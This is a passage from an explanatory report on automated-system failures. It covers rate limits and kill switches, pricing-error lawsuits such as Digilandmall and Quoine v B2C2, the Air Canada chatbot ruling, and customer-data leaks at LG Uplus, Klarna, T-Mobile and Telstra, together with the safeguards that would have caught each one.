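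Neither the regulation nor the law behind it deals specifically with AI. ESMA notes that some firms now use AI models, including generative ones, to produce the signals their trading software acts on, often with no person involved. It wants firms to consider this when they set their limits.

### The token bucket

One common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket is just a number in the system's memory, and it works like this:

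1. The bucket holds at most B tokens, each of which is a permit for one action.
2. The system adds r tokens a minute. When the bucket is full, it discards any extra ones.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If no tokens are left, the system refuses the action or makes it wait.

Over any period of T minutes, the system can therefore carry out at most

**B + rT actions**

since it can start with no more than B tokens and gains no more than rT along the way. B sets the largest sudden burst, and r sets the long-run rate. Network engineers use the same method to control data traffic. In the graph described in *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, a line of slope r shows a sender transmitting at a steady rate, and a sender that obeys the limit can never rise more than B above it.

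Amazon's cloud business, AWS, applies token buckets to the commands that customers' software sends to its servers. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, the bucket for commands that only look something up holds 100 tokens, so a customer can send 100 of them in one second, and any more in that second will fail. AWS sets lower limits for commands that change something, and even lower limits for those that use the most time and resources. A shop could copy this by letting its software read prices freely but limiting how often it changes them.

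### A worked example for a shop

Suppose a shop sells 20,000 products and normally changes about five prices a minute. It gives its pricing tool a bucket of 200 tokens and refills it at 10 tokens a minute. One night, when the bucket is full, a fault makes the tool try to set 2,000 wrong prices a minute.

| Time since the fault began | Wrong prices with no limit | Wrong prices with the token bucket |
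|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2,000 | 210 |
| 10 minutes | 20,000 | 300 |
| 30 minutes | 20,000 | 500 |
| 60 minutes | 20,000 | 800 |

Without the limit, the whole catalogue is wrong after 10 minutes. With it, 97.5% of the prices are still right after half an hour.

The bucket can also shorten the detection time. The fault uses 2,000 tokens a minute and the bucket regains only 10, so it is empty after about six seconds. On a normal day it would stay nearly full. If an empty bucket sets off an alarm, the shop could learn of the fault when only about 200 prices are wrong.

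A bucket on price changes does not limit sales, though. One customer ordered 59 phones from TV Village at a single wrong price. The shop would need a second bucket for orders. It could also set the price bucket to use one token for each pound taken off a price, instead of one for each change. Cutting a £500 television to a penny would then use about 500 tokens and cutting a £12.99 game about 13, so the tool would run out of tokens sooner when the errors were expensive.

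A tool that sets eight wrong prices a minute never empties the bucket, so it can make 11,520 errors in a day without being stopped. A lower refill rate would catch more of these slow faults but allow fewer correct price changes on busy days.

The limit can also slow the repair. If staff stop the fault after 30 minutes, restoring 500 prices through the same empty bucket will take another 50 minutes. They need a separate route for corrections, with its own checks, since a correction can be wrong too. If the system queues the changes it refuses, the wrong prices will go out later as new tokens arrive, unless somebody clears the queue first.

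### Limits and legitimate surges

A limit that stops a runaway program will sometimes delay legitimate changes too. If the shop in the example wants to reprice 3,000 products for a sale, the first 200 changes will go through at once, but the other 2,800 will take 4 hours and 40 minutes. Staff can start early or raise the limit for the evening.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls* acknowledges that brokers can also find it hard to block wrong orders without unduly restricting trading. Examiners found firms that had raised their limits before an expected surge in trading, such as before a change in a stock index's members, and some of these firms never lowered them again. More recently, FINRA has still found firms that don't make sure temporary increases are reversed.

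Amazon sellers can likewise forget to restore the old limit after a clearance sale. A better method is to give each increase an expiry time, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the new one. Under the European regulation, a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. These exceptions are temporary and apply to one particular trade.

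### Who may stop the system

Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Its technology staff instead tried to find and fix the fault while the system was trading. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Their hesitation is understandable. SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have held up real customers' orders. Whoever disconnected it would have had to answer for that, possibly over a false alarm. Staff also did not know how much the fault was costing while they diagnosed it, which was about $100 million every ten minutes on average.

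A firm can settle some of this in advance. For example, it could allow anyone on duty to disconnect the system without asking a manager if an account passes ten times its limit, and agree not to blame them if the alarm is false. The European regulation requires a written policy for using the kill function. Compliance staff must have direct access to that function or always be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency arrangements every year and be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

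The European throttle on repeated trading goes further, because the system stops automatically and a person is needed only to restart it. Knight's system kept trading while people worked out what was wrong. A throttle would have stopped it during that time, and a slow decision would have lost the firm some business instead of $10 million a minute. The throttle still depends on the person who restarts the system, and if it stops too often for no good reason, that person may get used to restarting it without checking for a problem.

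## MediaWorld: whether a €15 iPad sale can be undone, 2025

On 8 November 2025 the Italian electronics chain MediaWorld offered its loyalty-card holders a 13-inch iPad Air on its website for €15 instead of the usual €879. MediaWorld took the customers' money and either delivered the tablets or handed them over in its shops. Eleven days later it emailed the buyers to say that the price had been "clearly incorrect" and asked them to return the iPads or pay most of the difference.

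MediaWorld called this a technical error and gave no details, so it is unclear whether a pipeline failed or an employee entered the wrong price. No report mentions an AI model. A price floor would have stopped the sales, but by the time MediaWorld acted, customers already had the tablets. The company could get them back only if buyers returned them voluntarily or the law required them to.

### The two offers

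Thubron, in *A retailer sold iPad Airs for $17, now it wants them back*, describes the choice that MediaWorld gave each buyer:

- Return the iPad free of charge, and get back the €15 plus a €20 voucher.
- Keep the iPad and pay the rest of the usual price, less a discount of €150.

Keeping the iPad would have cost a buyer another €714, for a total of €729, 17% off the usual price. For every buyer who neither returned the iPad nor paid the extra, MediaWorld received €864 less than the usual price. Thubron writes only that several customers bought one, so the total loss is unknown. MediaWorld did not discover the mistake until the eleventh day, according to SlashGear's *Retailer Accidentally Sells iPads For Dollars, Begs Customers For Returns*.

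### An essential and recognisable mistake

MediaWorld said it was relying on "a legal principle aimed at preserving the contractual balance". This probably refers to Article 1428 of the Italian Civil Code, which lets a party annul a contract it made by mistake. The mistake must be essential, meaning it directly influenced the party's decision to agree. It must also be recognisable, meaning the other party should have noticed it with normal diligence.

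MediaWorld almost certainly did not mean to sell iPads for €15, so the dispute is about whether buyers should have recognised the mistake. The consumer lawyer Massimiliano Dona argued that MediaWorld would have to prove that a buyer knowingly took advantage of the error. He said shoppers see flash sales, app-only deals and Black Friday offers all the time, and could have taken even a 98% discount for aggressive marketing. He also pointed out that the email had no legal force by itself, so if buyers ignored it, MediaWorld would have to decide whether to take formal legal action.

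Dona is probably right about the email. His other argument is harder to reconcile with Thubron's description of the article, which bases the test on what a normally diligent person would have noticed and does not mention bad faith. MediaWorld's case may therefore be easier to make than Dona suggests.

Some buyers may also have weakened their legal position. PhoneArena reports that people who thought the price could be a mistake paid online and collected the iPad in a shop, so that they would already have it if the error was discovered. In court, this would be evidence that they had recognised the mistake.

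A clause about pricing errors could have protected MediaWorld, but the terms attached to the orders had none, according to 9to5Mac's *Retail chain accidentally sold iPad Airs for $17*. No court appears to have ruled on the sales. When SlashGear wrote about the case, MediaWorld had not announced whether it would keep pressing the buyers or let the sales stand.

### Cancelling before dispatch

MediaWorld could have cancelled the sales much more easily if it had noticed the error before handing over the iPads. Tom's Hardware Italia's *iPad a 15€* explains that in most online shops, the listed price is legally an invitation to customers to make an offer, which they do by clicking "buy". The automatic email that follows only confirms that the shop has received the offer. Under most shops' terms, the contract begins when the shop accepts the order or dispatches the goods, and until then the shop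 can refuse the order and refund the money.

Shops use this freedom when they notice a pricing error in time. In 2017 the American retailer Anthropologie listed an $8,000 sofa for $0, so customers paid only the $149 delivery charge, and it later cancelled all the orders. The handbag maker Marc Jacobs caught a similar error in 2022 before it had shipped anything. Amazon cancelled most of the penny orders of 2014.

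These terms let a shop cancel orders without going to court, provided its software does not accept them too early, as a Singapore shop's did in 2003. That shop's system automatically recorded each order as a "successful transaction" and emailed the customer a confirmation. In the court case that followed, both sides agreed that this was normally enough to make a contract.

### The S$66 printers

The shop, Digilandmall, sold computer equipment online. According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), the error began in a training session on 8 January 2003. Staff of a related company were learning to use a new template that could change prices on three websites at once. The template contained made-up prices and, to make the exercise more realistic, the product number of a real Hewlett-Packard laser printer. At about 3.36 p.m.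 an employee uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site.

Ordinary software then copied the contents to all three sites. The printer's price fell from S$3,854 to S$66, and the number 55 replaced its description. Nobody at the company noticed for almost five days. On the morning of 13 January a prospective customer asked an employee whether the price was right, and staff immediately took the printer off the websites.

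By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Honouring all the orders would have cost the company about S$15.5 million compared with selling at its usual price. The company refused, and six friends sued to get the 1,606 printers they had ordered, worth S$6.2 million, for S$106,000.

The six had placed their orders in the early hours of 13 January, after one of them heard about the price in an online chat. His friend guessed that somebody had posted the wrong price, and he replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He ordered 100 printers and then emailed 54 friends and business contacts, saying he did not know whether the price was an error but there was no harm in trying. Others in the group looked up the usual price, around US$2,000, and kept ordering, and one of them bought 760 printers.

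The buyers argued that low prices are common on the internet, perhaps because a shop is clearing old stock. The judges did not believe the buyers had thought this, since someone who expects a printer to be obsolete does not order a hundred of them to resell at a large profit.

### What the buyer knew

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) sets out the general problem, though it does not bind Italian courts. People normally have to keep their contracts even if they made a mistake, because trade would otherwise be very uncertain. The main exception is for a buyer who knows about the mistake, since that buyer cannot claim that the two sides really agreed on the price.

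The court distinguished actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which means that a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have known. The results differ as follows:

| The buyer's knowledge and conduct | What happens to the contract |
|---|---|
| Knew of the mistake, or deliberately ignored obvious signs of it | It is void, as if it had never existed |
| Had only constructive knowledge, but also acted improperly, for example by keeping quiet about a suspicion | It is voidable, so a court may set it aside |
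| Had only constructive knowledge and did nothing improper | It stands |
| Had no reason to suspect a mistake | It stands |

The High Court had thought that constructive knowledge alone could make a contract void. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, so an innocent person who later buys one of the printers might lose it. If the contract is only voidable, the court can take that person's interests into account.

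Judges infer what a buyer knew from the circumstances, such as the size of the order, the buyer's experience and how quickly the buyer acted. One of the six phoned the shop later that day to check his orders. He argued that the call showed good faith, but the court took it as confirmation that he had had doubts all along and should have waited until the morning to order. The court also considered the shop's carelessness, but said this did not by itself rule out relief.

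The six lost, two years to the day after they had placed their orders.

The printers in the Singapore case and the MediaWorld iPads were both sold at 98.3% off, but the size of the discount may not be enough to decide whether a sale can be undone. The judges in Singapore also had evidence from a chat log, a mass email and orders for over a hundred printers at a time. A MediaWorld customer who bought one iPad for personal use in November, on an offer for loyalty-card holders, has a much better claim to have believed the price. An Italian court applying the same reasoning could reach different answers for different buyers.

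### When both sides are programs

It is harder to ask what the buyer knew if the buyer is a program. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with such a case. Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded one cryptocurrency for another. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means keeping up a steady supply of offers to buy and sell. All the programs involved were ordinary software, and the error developed over six days:

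1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders for the trade between ether and bitcoin. Someone had switched off the error notification, so no alert went out.
2. Customers gradually used up the orders that were left.
3. On 19 April there were so few orders that the exchange's software miscalculated the position of two customers who had borrowed ether. It treated them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
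4. The trading firm B2C2 had a program that worked out its prices from other people's orders. With too few orders to go on, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the market rate.
5. The programs completed 13 trades, in which the two customers paid 3,092.5 bitcoins for ether worth about 12.4.

One of those customers had only about 13.5 bitcoins, but the exchange's software sold about 3,000 on the customer's behalf without checking the balance. As at Knight Capital, nothing compared the program's output with a known total.

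Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the entries in its accounts. This was technically easy, but B2C2 sued, because a completed order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms of use. Quoine had posted a separate statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this statement was not part of the contract. A shop that wants a clause about pricing errors should therefore put it in the terms that customers accept.

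Quoine also argued that the mistake about the price made the trades void, but four of the five judges rejected this. Because a program cannot know anything, these judges looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he had set out to profit from such a mistake.

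The majority concluded that he had not. Boonen had added the preset price mainly to keep the program running if there were no other orders, and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority also doubted that the two customers had made the kind of mistake that could void the contract. Both sides' programs had set the price as their designers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract, not its terms.

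Quoine therefore owed B2C2 damages, and the court left the amount to be decided later. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoins because their price had risen so much that doing so would have caused it substantial hardship.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed a court to undo an automated trade if both sides recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as they saw the trade and nobody else had relied on it in the meantime. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a chance to review each deal, and that the email showed only what B2C2 knew afterwards.

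Mance's approach seems fairer in this case, since B2C2 stood to make a huge profit from somebody else's password change. The majority's approach is more predictable, but it makes errors harder to undo when customers use software to buy. A program that orders ink whenever the price is below £20 gives its owner no reason to suspect a mistake at £1. The owner of a program written to find and buy goods at 98% off would probably have a weaker case, because its programmer would expect most of those prices to be errors. Tom's Hardware Italia describes online communities, with thousands of members, that hunt for such prices and might use such a program.

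The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The programmer's intentions are then a good guide to what the program does. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said "to have a mind of its own". If an AI agent accepts an absurd price, its developer may never have thought about prices.

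### Zappos honours its mistake

A firm can also decide not to use its legal rights. In 2010 the American shoe and clothing retailer Zappos lost $1.6 million by fulfilling orders placed during a six-hour pricing mistake on its sister website, 6pm. The mistake capped the price of everything on the site at $49.95. An article in Digital Commerce 360 attributes it to someone entering the pricing rules wrongly, so ordinary software applied a human error across the whole site.

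The cap set a maximum price, so setting it too low had the same effect as a discount. Only a separate minimum price for each product would have caught the error.

Zappos might not have recovered much by going to court anyway. At $49.95, a $500 handbag is 90% off, but $60 shoes are only 17% off, which looks like a normal sale. The firm would have had to sort through the orders and argue about what each customer should have noticed. Digital Commerce 360 says the decision brought Zappos good publicity. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures and carries a note promoting the pricing-software company Pricefx.

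Amazon tried a compromise the same year, after it sold Marvel graphic novels for 48 hours at $15 instead of as much as $125. It cancelled many of the orders but let some customers buy one copy each at the low price. After complaints, it also issued $25 gift cards.

### When the customer loses

So far the firm has been asking for its money back, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian customer lost money because the airline's chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada did not disclose what kind of software the chatbot used, so it is unclear whether it was a language model.

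After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that the airline offers to people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied within the week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

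Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there. Customers also have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

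The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. This differs from the pricing cases, but what the customer could have noticed matters here too. The chatbot's answer sounded like a normal airline policy, so Moffatt had no reason to doubt it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because Rivers's total for the two fares is C$10 less than their sum.

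### How far the law works as a rollback

The law, like a price floor, is most useful to a shop when the price is absurd. But a floor acts before the sale, while Digilandmall waited two years for its final judgment, and Quoine waited nearly three and lost. For a single €15 iPad, a lawsuit could easily cost more than the tablet. MediaWorld's offer of a voucher or a discount was probably a more practical way to get something back, whatever its legal force.

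Smaller pricing errors are harder for a shop to undo. Suppose a pipeline wrongly takes 20% off a £500 television and the shop sells 1,000 of them. The shop loses £100,000, and it has almost no chance of getting the money back once the televisions have shipped, because no buyer had reason to suspect an error. A price floor set at the product's cost might not catch the error either.

Overcharged customers have to notice the error before they can complain. In 2017 Uber charged a passenger in Toronto C$18,518.50 for a 20-minute ride, according to Digital Commerce 360. The error was obvious, but Uber at first refused to drop the charge. It gave a full refund only after criticism on social media. Moffatt had a screenshot and a written admission from the airline, but still waited 15 months for a decision.

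If a billing system overcharges 100,000 customers by £1 each, few will notice and hardly any will think it worth a claim. The firm would then keep £100,000 it was not owed. It may not know about the error either, because customers who notice nothing do not call. To find it, the firm would have to check a sample of its bills against its price list.

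## Telecom customers' records shown to strangers: LG Uplus, T-Mobile and Telstra

When a company sends one customer's records to another, the first customer usually notices nothing, and the second may notice but doesn't always report it. In December 2025 the South Korean mobile operator LG Uplus showed strangers summaries of other people's phone calls for almost 15 hours, and didn't know it was doing so for the first 14.

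The summaries came from ixi-O, an AI call assistant that LG Uplus launched in November 2024. The app records calls, summarises them and warns of likely phone fraud. An AI model wrote the summaries, but ordinary software sent them to the wrong people. Nothing suggests that AI played any part in the 2023 leak at T-Mobile US or in the leak at the Australian phone company Telstra that came to light in 2022.

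### The night of 2 December

While LG Uplus was improving the app's servers that evening, a worker misconfigured a cache. From 8 p.m. until 10:59 the next morning, some people who installed or reinstalled ixi-O could see other customers' calls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure*. The app showed the data of 36 customers to 101 other people, who could see the phone number at the other end of each call, the time of the call and a summary of the conversation. The count of 36 excludes the people those customers spoke with, whose numbers and summarized words were also exposed.

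LG Uplus learned of the leak at about 10 a.m. on 3 December, from a report that "summaries of other people's calls are visible", according to BizHankook's *'The Most Sensitive Personal Information' AI Call Summaries Trigger Security Warning*. Detecting the leak therefore took 14 hours, and stopping it took 59 minutes.

Some accounts say the whole leak lasted 30 minutes. That figure probably comes from a company statement, reported by Total Telecom, that LG Uplus resolved the issue within 30 minutes of discovering it. This excludes the time before discovery, and it still doesn't match the company's own end time of 10:59. Perhaps engineers corrected the setting by 10:30 and the last wrong summaries disappeared half an hour later.

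At Knight Capital, staff saw the problem almost at once and spent nearly all of the 45 minutes trying to stop it. At LG Uplus, most of the time passed before anyone noticed the leak. Noticing it in half the time would have made the leak 47% shorter, while stopping it in half the time once noticed would have made it only 3% shorter.

The leak was small, probably because the app fetches old summaries from the server only after someone installs it. Other customers already had theirs on their phones. On average, the app showed a stranger's calls to one new person every nine minutes. A first-time user has no calls to summarise, so a list of calls should have looked odd, but the company apparently heard nothing until morning.

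### Why the summaries were on a server

Without the AI model, the same leak would have revealed only a log of who had called whom and when. The model's summaries also revealed what people had talked about, in a form a stranger could read in seconds.

LG Uplus had told customers that this information stayed on their phones. LG's press release (2024) about extending ixi-O to older iPhones listed call recording and summaries as "on-device" features. BizHankook reported that on 13 November 2025, less than three weeks before the leak, the executive Choi Yoon-ho told a press conference that recordings and summaries were "safely stored within customers' mobile phones". But the app's privacy policy allowed LG Uplus to keep the summaries on a server for six months.

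LG Uplus explained the design on 10 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Some Features Not Fully On-Device, Processed via Server*. The phone turns speech into text and checks for signs of fraud, and the recording never leaves the phone. To get a summary, the app sends the text to the AI model on a server, a step the company blamed on "current technological limitations". With the customer's consent, the server then keeps the summary so that the customer can recover it after changing phones or reinstalling the app.

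LG Uplus also said it deletes the text as soon as the summary is ready. This is hard to reconcile with its privacy policy. The Asia Business Daily found that, according to the policy, full transcripts had gone to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and the data would be kept for 18 months for work on service quality. The company may have meant only the copy on its own server.

Encrypting the stored summaries did not help, because this kind of encryption mainly protects against theft of the stored files. The service still has to decrypt a summary to show it to its owner, and if it mixes up two customers, it will decrypt the summary for the wrong one.

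LG Uplus was testing a small language model that could write the summaries on the phone, so conversations would not have to go to a server to be summarized. There would still be a reason to send data to a server, because customers who lose their phones can recover old summaries only if there is a copy somewhere else.

### How a cache sends out the wrong page

LG Uplus has said only that it made a "cache configuration error". One well-known mistake is a cache key that leaves out the customer's identity. In an app like ixi-O, it would work like this:

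1. Anna reinstalls the app, which asks the server for "my call summaries".
2. The server checks Anna's login and looks in the cache under the key "call-summaries". It finds nothing there, so it fetches her summaries from the database.
3. It sends them to Anna and stores a copy in the cache under "call-summaries".
4. Ben installs the app a few minutes later. The server checks his login, which is valid, and looks under the same key.
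5. It finds Anna's summaries and sends them to Ben without consulting the database.
6. Everyone who asks after Ben also gets Anna's summaries, until the copy expires. The next person then gets the right summaries, and the cache stores those for whoever follows.

If the key had included Anna's customer number, as in "call-summaries, customer 4821", the server would have found nothing under Ben's number and fetched his own records. The login check works correctly, but the server doesn't use the result when it looks in the cache.

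Between one and six strangers saw each LG Uplus customer's data, which fits this explanation. In ChatGPT's 2023 leak, the answer to a cancelled request went to the next user of the same connection. A fault of that kind would more likely have shown each answer to only one stranger.

An engineer who tests an update with only one account could easily miss a bad cache key. The first request fills the cache and the second gets the same account's data, so everything looks right.

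### Klarna and ChatGPT

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had a much faster leak on 27 May 2021, when its app showed customers the accounts of random strangers after an update. The times below come from a statement by Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, which Verdict (2021) quoted at length, and from OpenAI's report on ChatGPT.

| | LG Uplus, 2025 | Klarna, 2021 | ChatGPT payment data, 2023 |
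|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 14 hours | 15 minutes | Found only after the leak had ended |
| Stopping time | 59 minutes | Just under 17 minutes | None |
| Whole leak | 15 hours | About 31 minutes | 9 hours |
| Customers exposed | 36 | Probably at most 9,500 | At most 1.2% of the paying subscribers active at the time |

Klarna exposed up to 300 customers a minute. At that rate, a leak as long as LG Uplus's would have exposed about 275,000 customers.

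Siemiatkowski blamed human error and a poor risk assessment of one subsystem, but he did not say which subsystem or mention a cache. In a version of the statement that NoCash quoted, he said Klarna had followed its release process and the bug had got through anyway. If so, the process had no step that would catch a bug like this.

The companies' descriptions of what strangers could do also need some caution. Klarna said that card and bank details appeared only in obscured form. But a customer in London reported that she could see parts of other people's card details and could remove their cards or add new ones, according to Finextra. A cached page is only a copy, so it would not normally let her change someone else's cards. If she was right, Klarna's servers were treating her as the other customer.

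OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. When it investigated further, it discovered that the same bug might have exposed payment details, so the shutdown had stopped that leak before OpenAI knew about it. Some subscription emails had also gone to the wrong people, showing another customer's card type and last four digits.

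Both companies shut out their users while they dealt with the fault, which Knight had failed to do. Klarna's decision was less disruptive because it closed only its app, so shops could still take payments through Klarna and customers could still use its card. A company that can switch off one feature at a time will probably act sooner than one that has to shut down everything.

### Three hours at T-Mobile

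T-Mobile customers made the company's leak public while it was still happening. From about 11:30 p.m. Pacific time on 19 September 2023, people wrote on X that they could see strangers' information in their own accounts. Fierce Wireless reported that the company appeared to cut off online access for all customers at about 2:30 a.m. One customer told the site he had seen other people's names, bills, addresses, call logs and saved payment methods.

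T-Mobile blamed a "temporary system glitch" during a planned overnight update and said it involved fewer than 100 customers. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the payment data was masked, according to Insurance Journal. The company did not disclose what had gone wrong or when its staff first knew, so it is unclear how much of the three hours passed before they noticed the problem and how much they spent stopping it.

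T-Mobile's count of under 100 may be correct, though it seems low for a leak that so many people were discussing in the middle of the night. If T-Mobile counted the customers whose information appeared, many more people could have seen it. At LG Uplus, nearly three people saw customer information for every customer exposed.

Moderators of the T-Mobile forum on Reddit banned posts about the leak because they did "not want to exacerbate the issue", according to Dark Reading's *T-Mobile Racks Up Third Consumer Data Exposure of 2023* (2023). The ban made some sense because people who read about the leak might log in to check, and each login could show them another stranger's account. But public complaints are also one way a company learns of a leak. It would have been better to direct people to a contact at T-Mobile who could act on their reports at night.

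Companies often update their systems at night because fewer customers are using them, so a fault causes fewer wrong actions per minute. But the fault can also take longer to detect, since fewer customers and staff are awake to notice it. Klarna's bug appeared at 10:49 on a Thursday morning, and the company detected it within 15 minutes, though by then it was spreading quickly. Updating during the day, starting with a small share of customers, could keep the number of wrong actions per minute low and still allow quick detection.

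### Telstra's unlisted numbers

Telstra's leak went on for years and did not involve a cache. Australians can ask for an unlisted or "silent" number, which phone companies must leave out of public directories. Some ask because they are afraid of being found.

Telstra disclosed many customers' unlisted phone numbers, along with their names and addresses. The telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), found that 24,005 of the numbers had appeared in the White Pages, the public phone directory. It also found 139,402 entries in a database Telstra's operators use to answer directory enquiries. Some numbers were in both. More than 140,000 customers were affected, mostly in 2021 and 2022, according to ACMA's *Telstra discloses thousands of unlisted phone numbers* (2024).

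The customer's choice is stored in one set of records, and the directories use others. Thryv, a separate company, publishes the White Pages for Telstra and also receives data from other phone companies. A customer may ask for a silent number at any time, and if the change reaches the main records but not the copies, the directories will keep listing the number. In *An update for our unlisted service customers*, Telstra's finance chief, Ackland, called the cause "a misalignment of databases" but gave no further details.

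A cache is also a copy that can differ from the original, but it usually expires after minutes or hours, while a wrong entry in a phone directory stays until somebody corrects it. The wrong entry also looks like a correct one, because a directory is supposed to show people's names, numbers and addresses.

ACMA's *Investigation Report* (2024) found that Telstra had not kept unlisted numbers out of the White Pages as far as practicable from July 2013 to July 2023. Telstra first reported the problem to ACMA on 3 October 2022. Assuming it had discovered the problem shortly before then, it took about nine years to notice it and another nine months to end it. Individual numbers may have been public for much less time. Telstra sent ACMA six more reports, and in April 2023 it was still working on what it called a permanent fix.

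Telstra gave two different accounts of its checks. Pedestrian.TV reported that Ackland told a radio station the company had found the error through "our regular audit and reconciliation processes". But Telstra admitted to ACMA that it had not taken "proactive steps to confirm" that the White Pages matched its own records. Both could be true if the regular checks covered only the other database or had started recently. If Telstra had been comparing all the records throughout, it should have found the error years earlier.

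Telstra had also had warnings. In 2021 it paid A$2.53 million after failing nearly 50,000 times to correctly record in a national database that a customer had chosen an unlisted number. The penalty also covered more than 65,000 failures to supply or update data for customers of its Belong brand, and averaged about A$22 per failure across both groups. ACMA's *Telstra pays $2.5 million penalty for customer privacy and public safety failures* (2021) notes that the regulator had found breaches of the same obligations in 2019.

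In 2024 the regulator ordered Telstra to compare its customer records with both directories at least once every six months, but did not fine it. Telstra must remove wrong entries from the online directory and the enquiries database within two business days of finding them. The order by ACMA (2024) also requires staff training and an independent audit. If Telstra disobeys, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$10 million per contravention.

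Telstra's automatic comparison ran only every six months, so a wrong entry could stay online for up to six months, or three on average if errors appeared at random times. Comparing the records every night would probably cost little more once the software existed. Telstra told the news agency AAP in 2024 that it had upgraded its systems and now ran "regular sweeps" for mismatches.

### Which safeguards catch which errors

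These leaks could have come from at least four different faults, and no single safeguard would catch them all.

| Safeguard | Cache key without the customer's identity | Leftover answer, as at ChatGPT | Server treats one customer as another | Outdated directory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the customer's identity in every key | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Keep personal pages out of the cache | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
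| Compare the record's owner with the login | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Test with two accounts | Catches it | May catch it under heavy load | Usually catches it | No effect |
| Compare copies with the original records | No effect | No effect | No effect | Catches it |

Shared code can add the customer's identity to each cache key automatically, so engineers don't have to remember to. The code can take the identity from the verified login and refuse to store anything personal without it. The cache's configuration also needs protection, since that is where LG Uplus made its mistake.

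Leaving personal pages out of the cache is safer but gives the database more work. For ixi-O's summaries, a cache probably saved very little work. Caches are most useful when many people want the same answer or one person wants it repeatedly, and few people reinstall a phone app often.

The third safeguard in the table compares the customer number on the record with the one on the login just before the server sends a page. If the record is Anna's and the login is Ben's, the server withholds the page and alerts staff. OpenAI added such a check after its leak. At LG Uplus, one could have alerted staff to the first wrong summary, so they wouldn't have had to wait for a complaint. The check fails if the login is wrong, as it may have been at Klarna, because the record and the login then have the same wrong number.

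A two-account test checks what customers would see. A program logs in as two made-up customers, requests the same page from both accounts and checks that each gets only its own data. It has to use the same cache settings as real customers. For ixi-O it would also have to imitate a fresh installation, because only people who had just installed the app saw the wrong summaries. To find a timing error like the one at Lloyds, it would have to send many requests at almost the same moment, and for ChatGPT's bug it would also have to cancel some of them.

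The test is also useful after release. If LG Uplus had run it every five minutes that night and still taken 59 minutes to stop the leak, the leak would have lasted about an hour. At the average rate, about seven strangers would have seen someone else's calls, instead of 101. The test program might receive real customers' records if something goes wrong, so it should report the mismatch without saving them.

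Storing less also limits the harm from unforeseen faults. If LG Uplus kept summaries for one month instead of six, a leak could expose about a sixth as many for a customer with a steady number of calls. It could also encrypt each backup with a key that only the customer holds, so that strangers could not read it, but customers who lost the key would lose their old summaries. Encryption would work best once phones can write the summaries themselves, because LG Uplus's server currently has to read the conversation to summarise it.

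Phone companies cannot delete everything that might leak, though. Australia's emergency services use the national number database to help locate callers, according to ACMA, and they need unlisted numbers as much as listed ones. Limiting who can see these records is the better protection.

### After the rollback

If an update caused a leak, rolling it back can stop more people from seeing the data. Wrong answers can stay in the cache until they expire, though, so staff should empty it as well. Copies may also have reached customers' phones.

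At LG Uplus, the exposure ended at 10:59 on 3 December, but the app was designed to restore old summaries to a phone, so some of the 101 phones may have kept what they received.

The company cannot remove or correct other copies. OpenAI could not recall the emails it had sent to the wrong subscribers. ACMA's order requires Telstra to remove a number quickly only from the online White Pages and the enquiries database. Telstra cannot correct the printed directories that people already have at home, so it has to leave the number out of the next edition.

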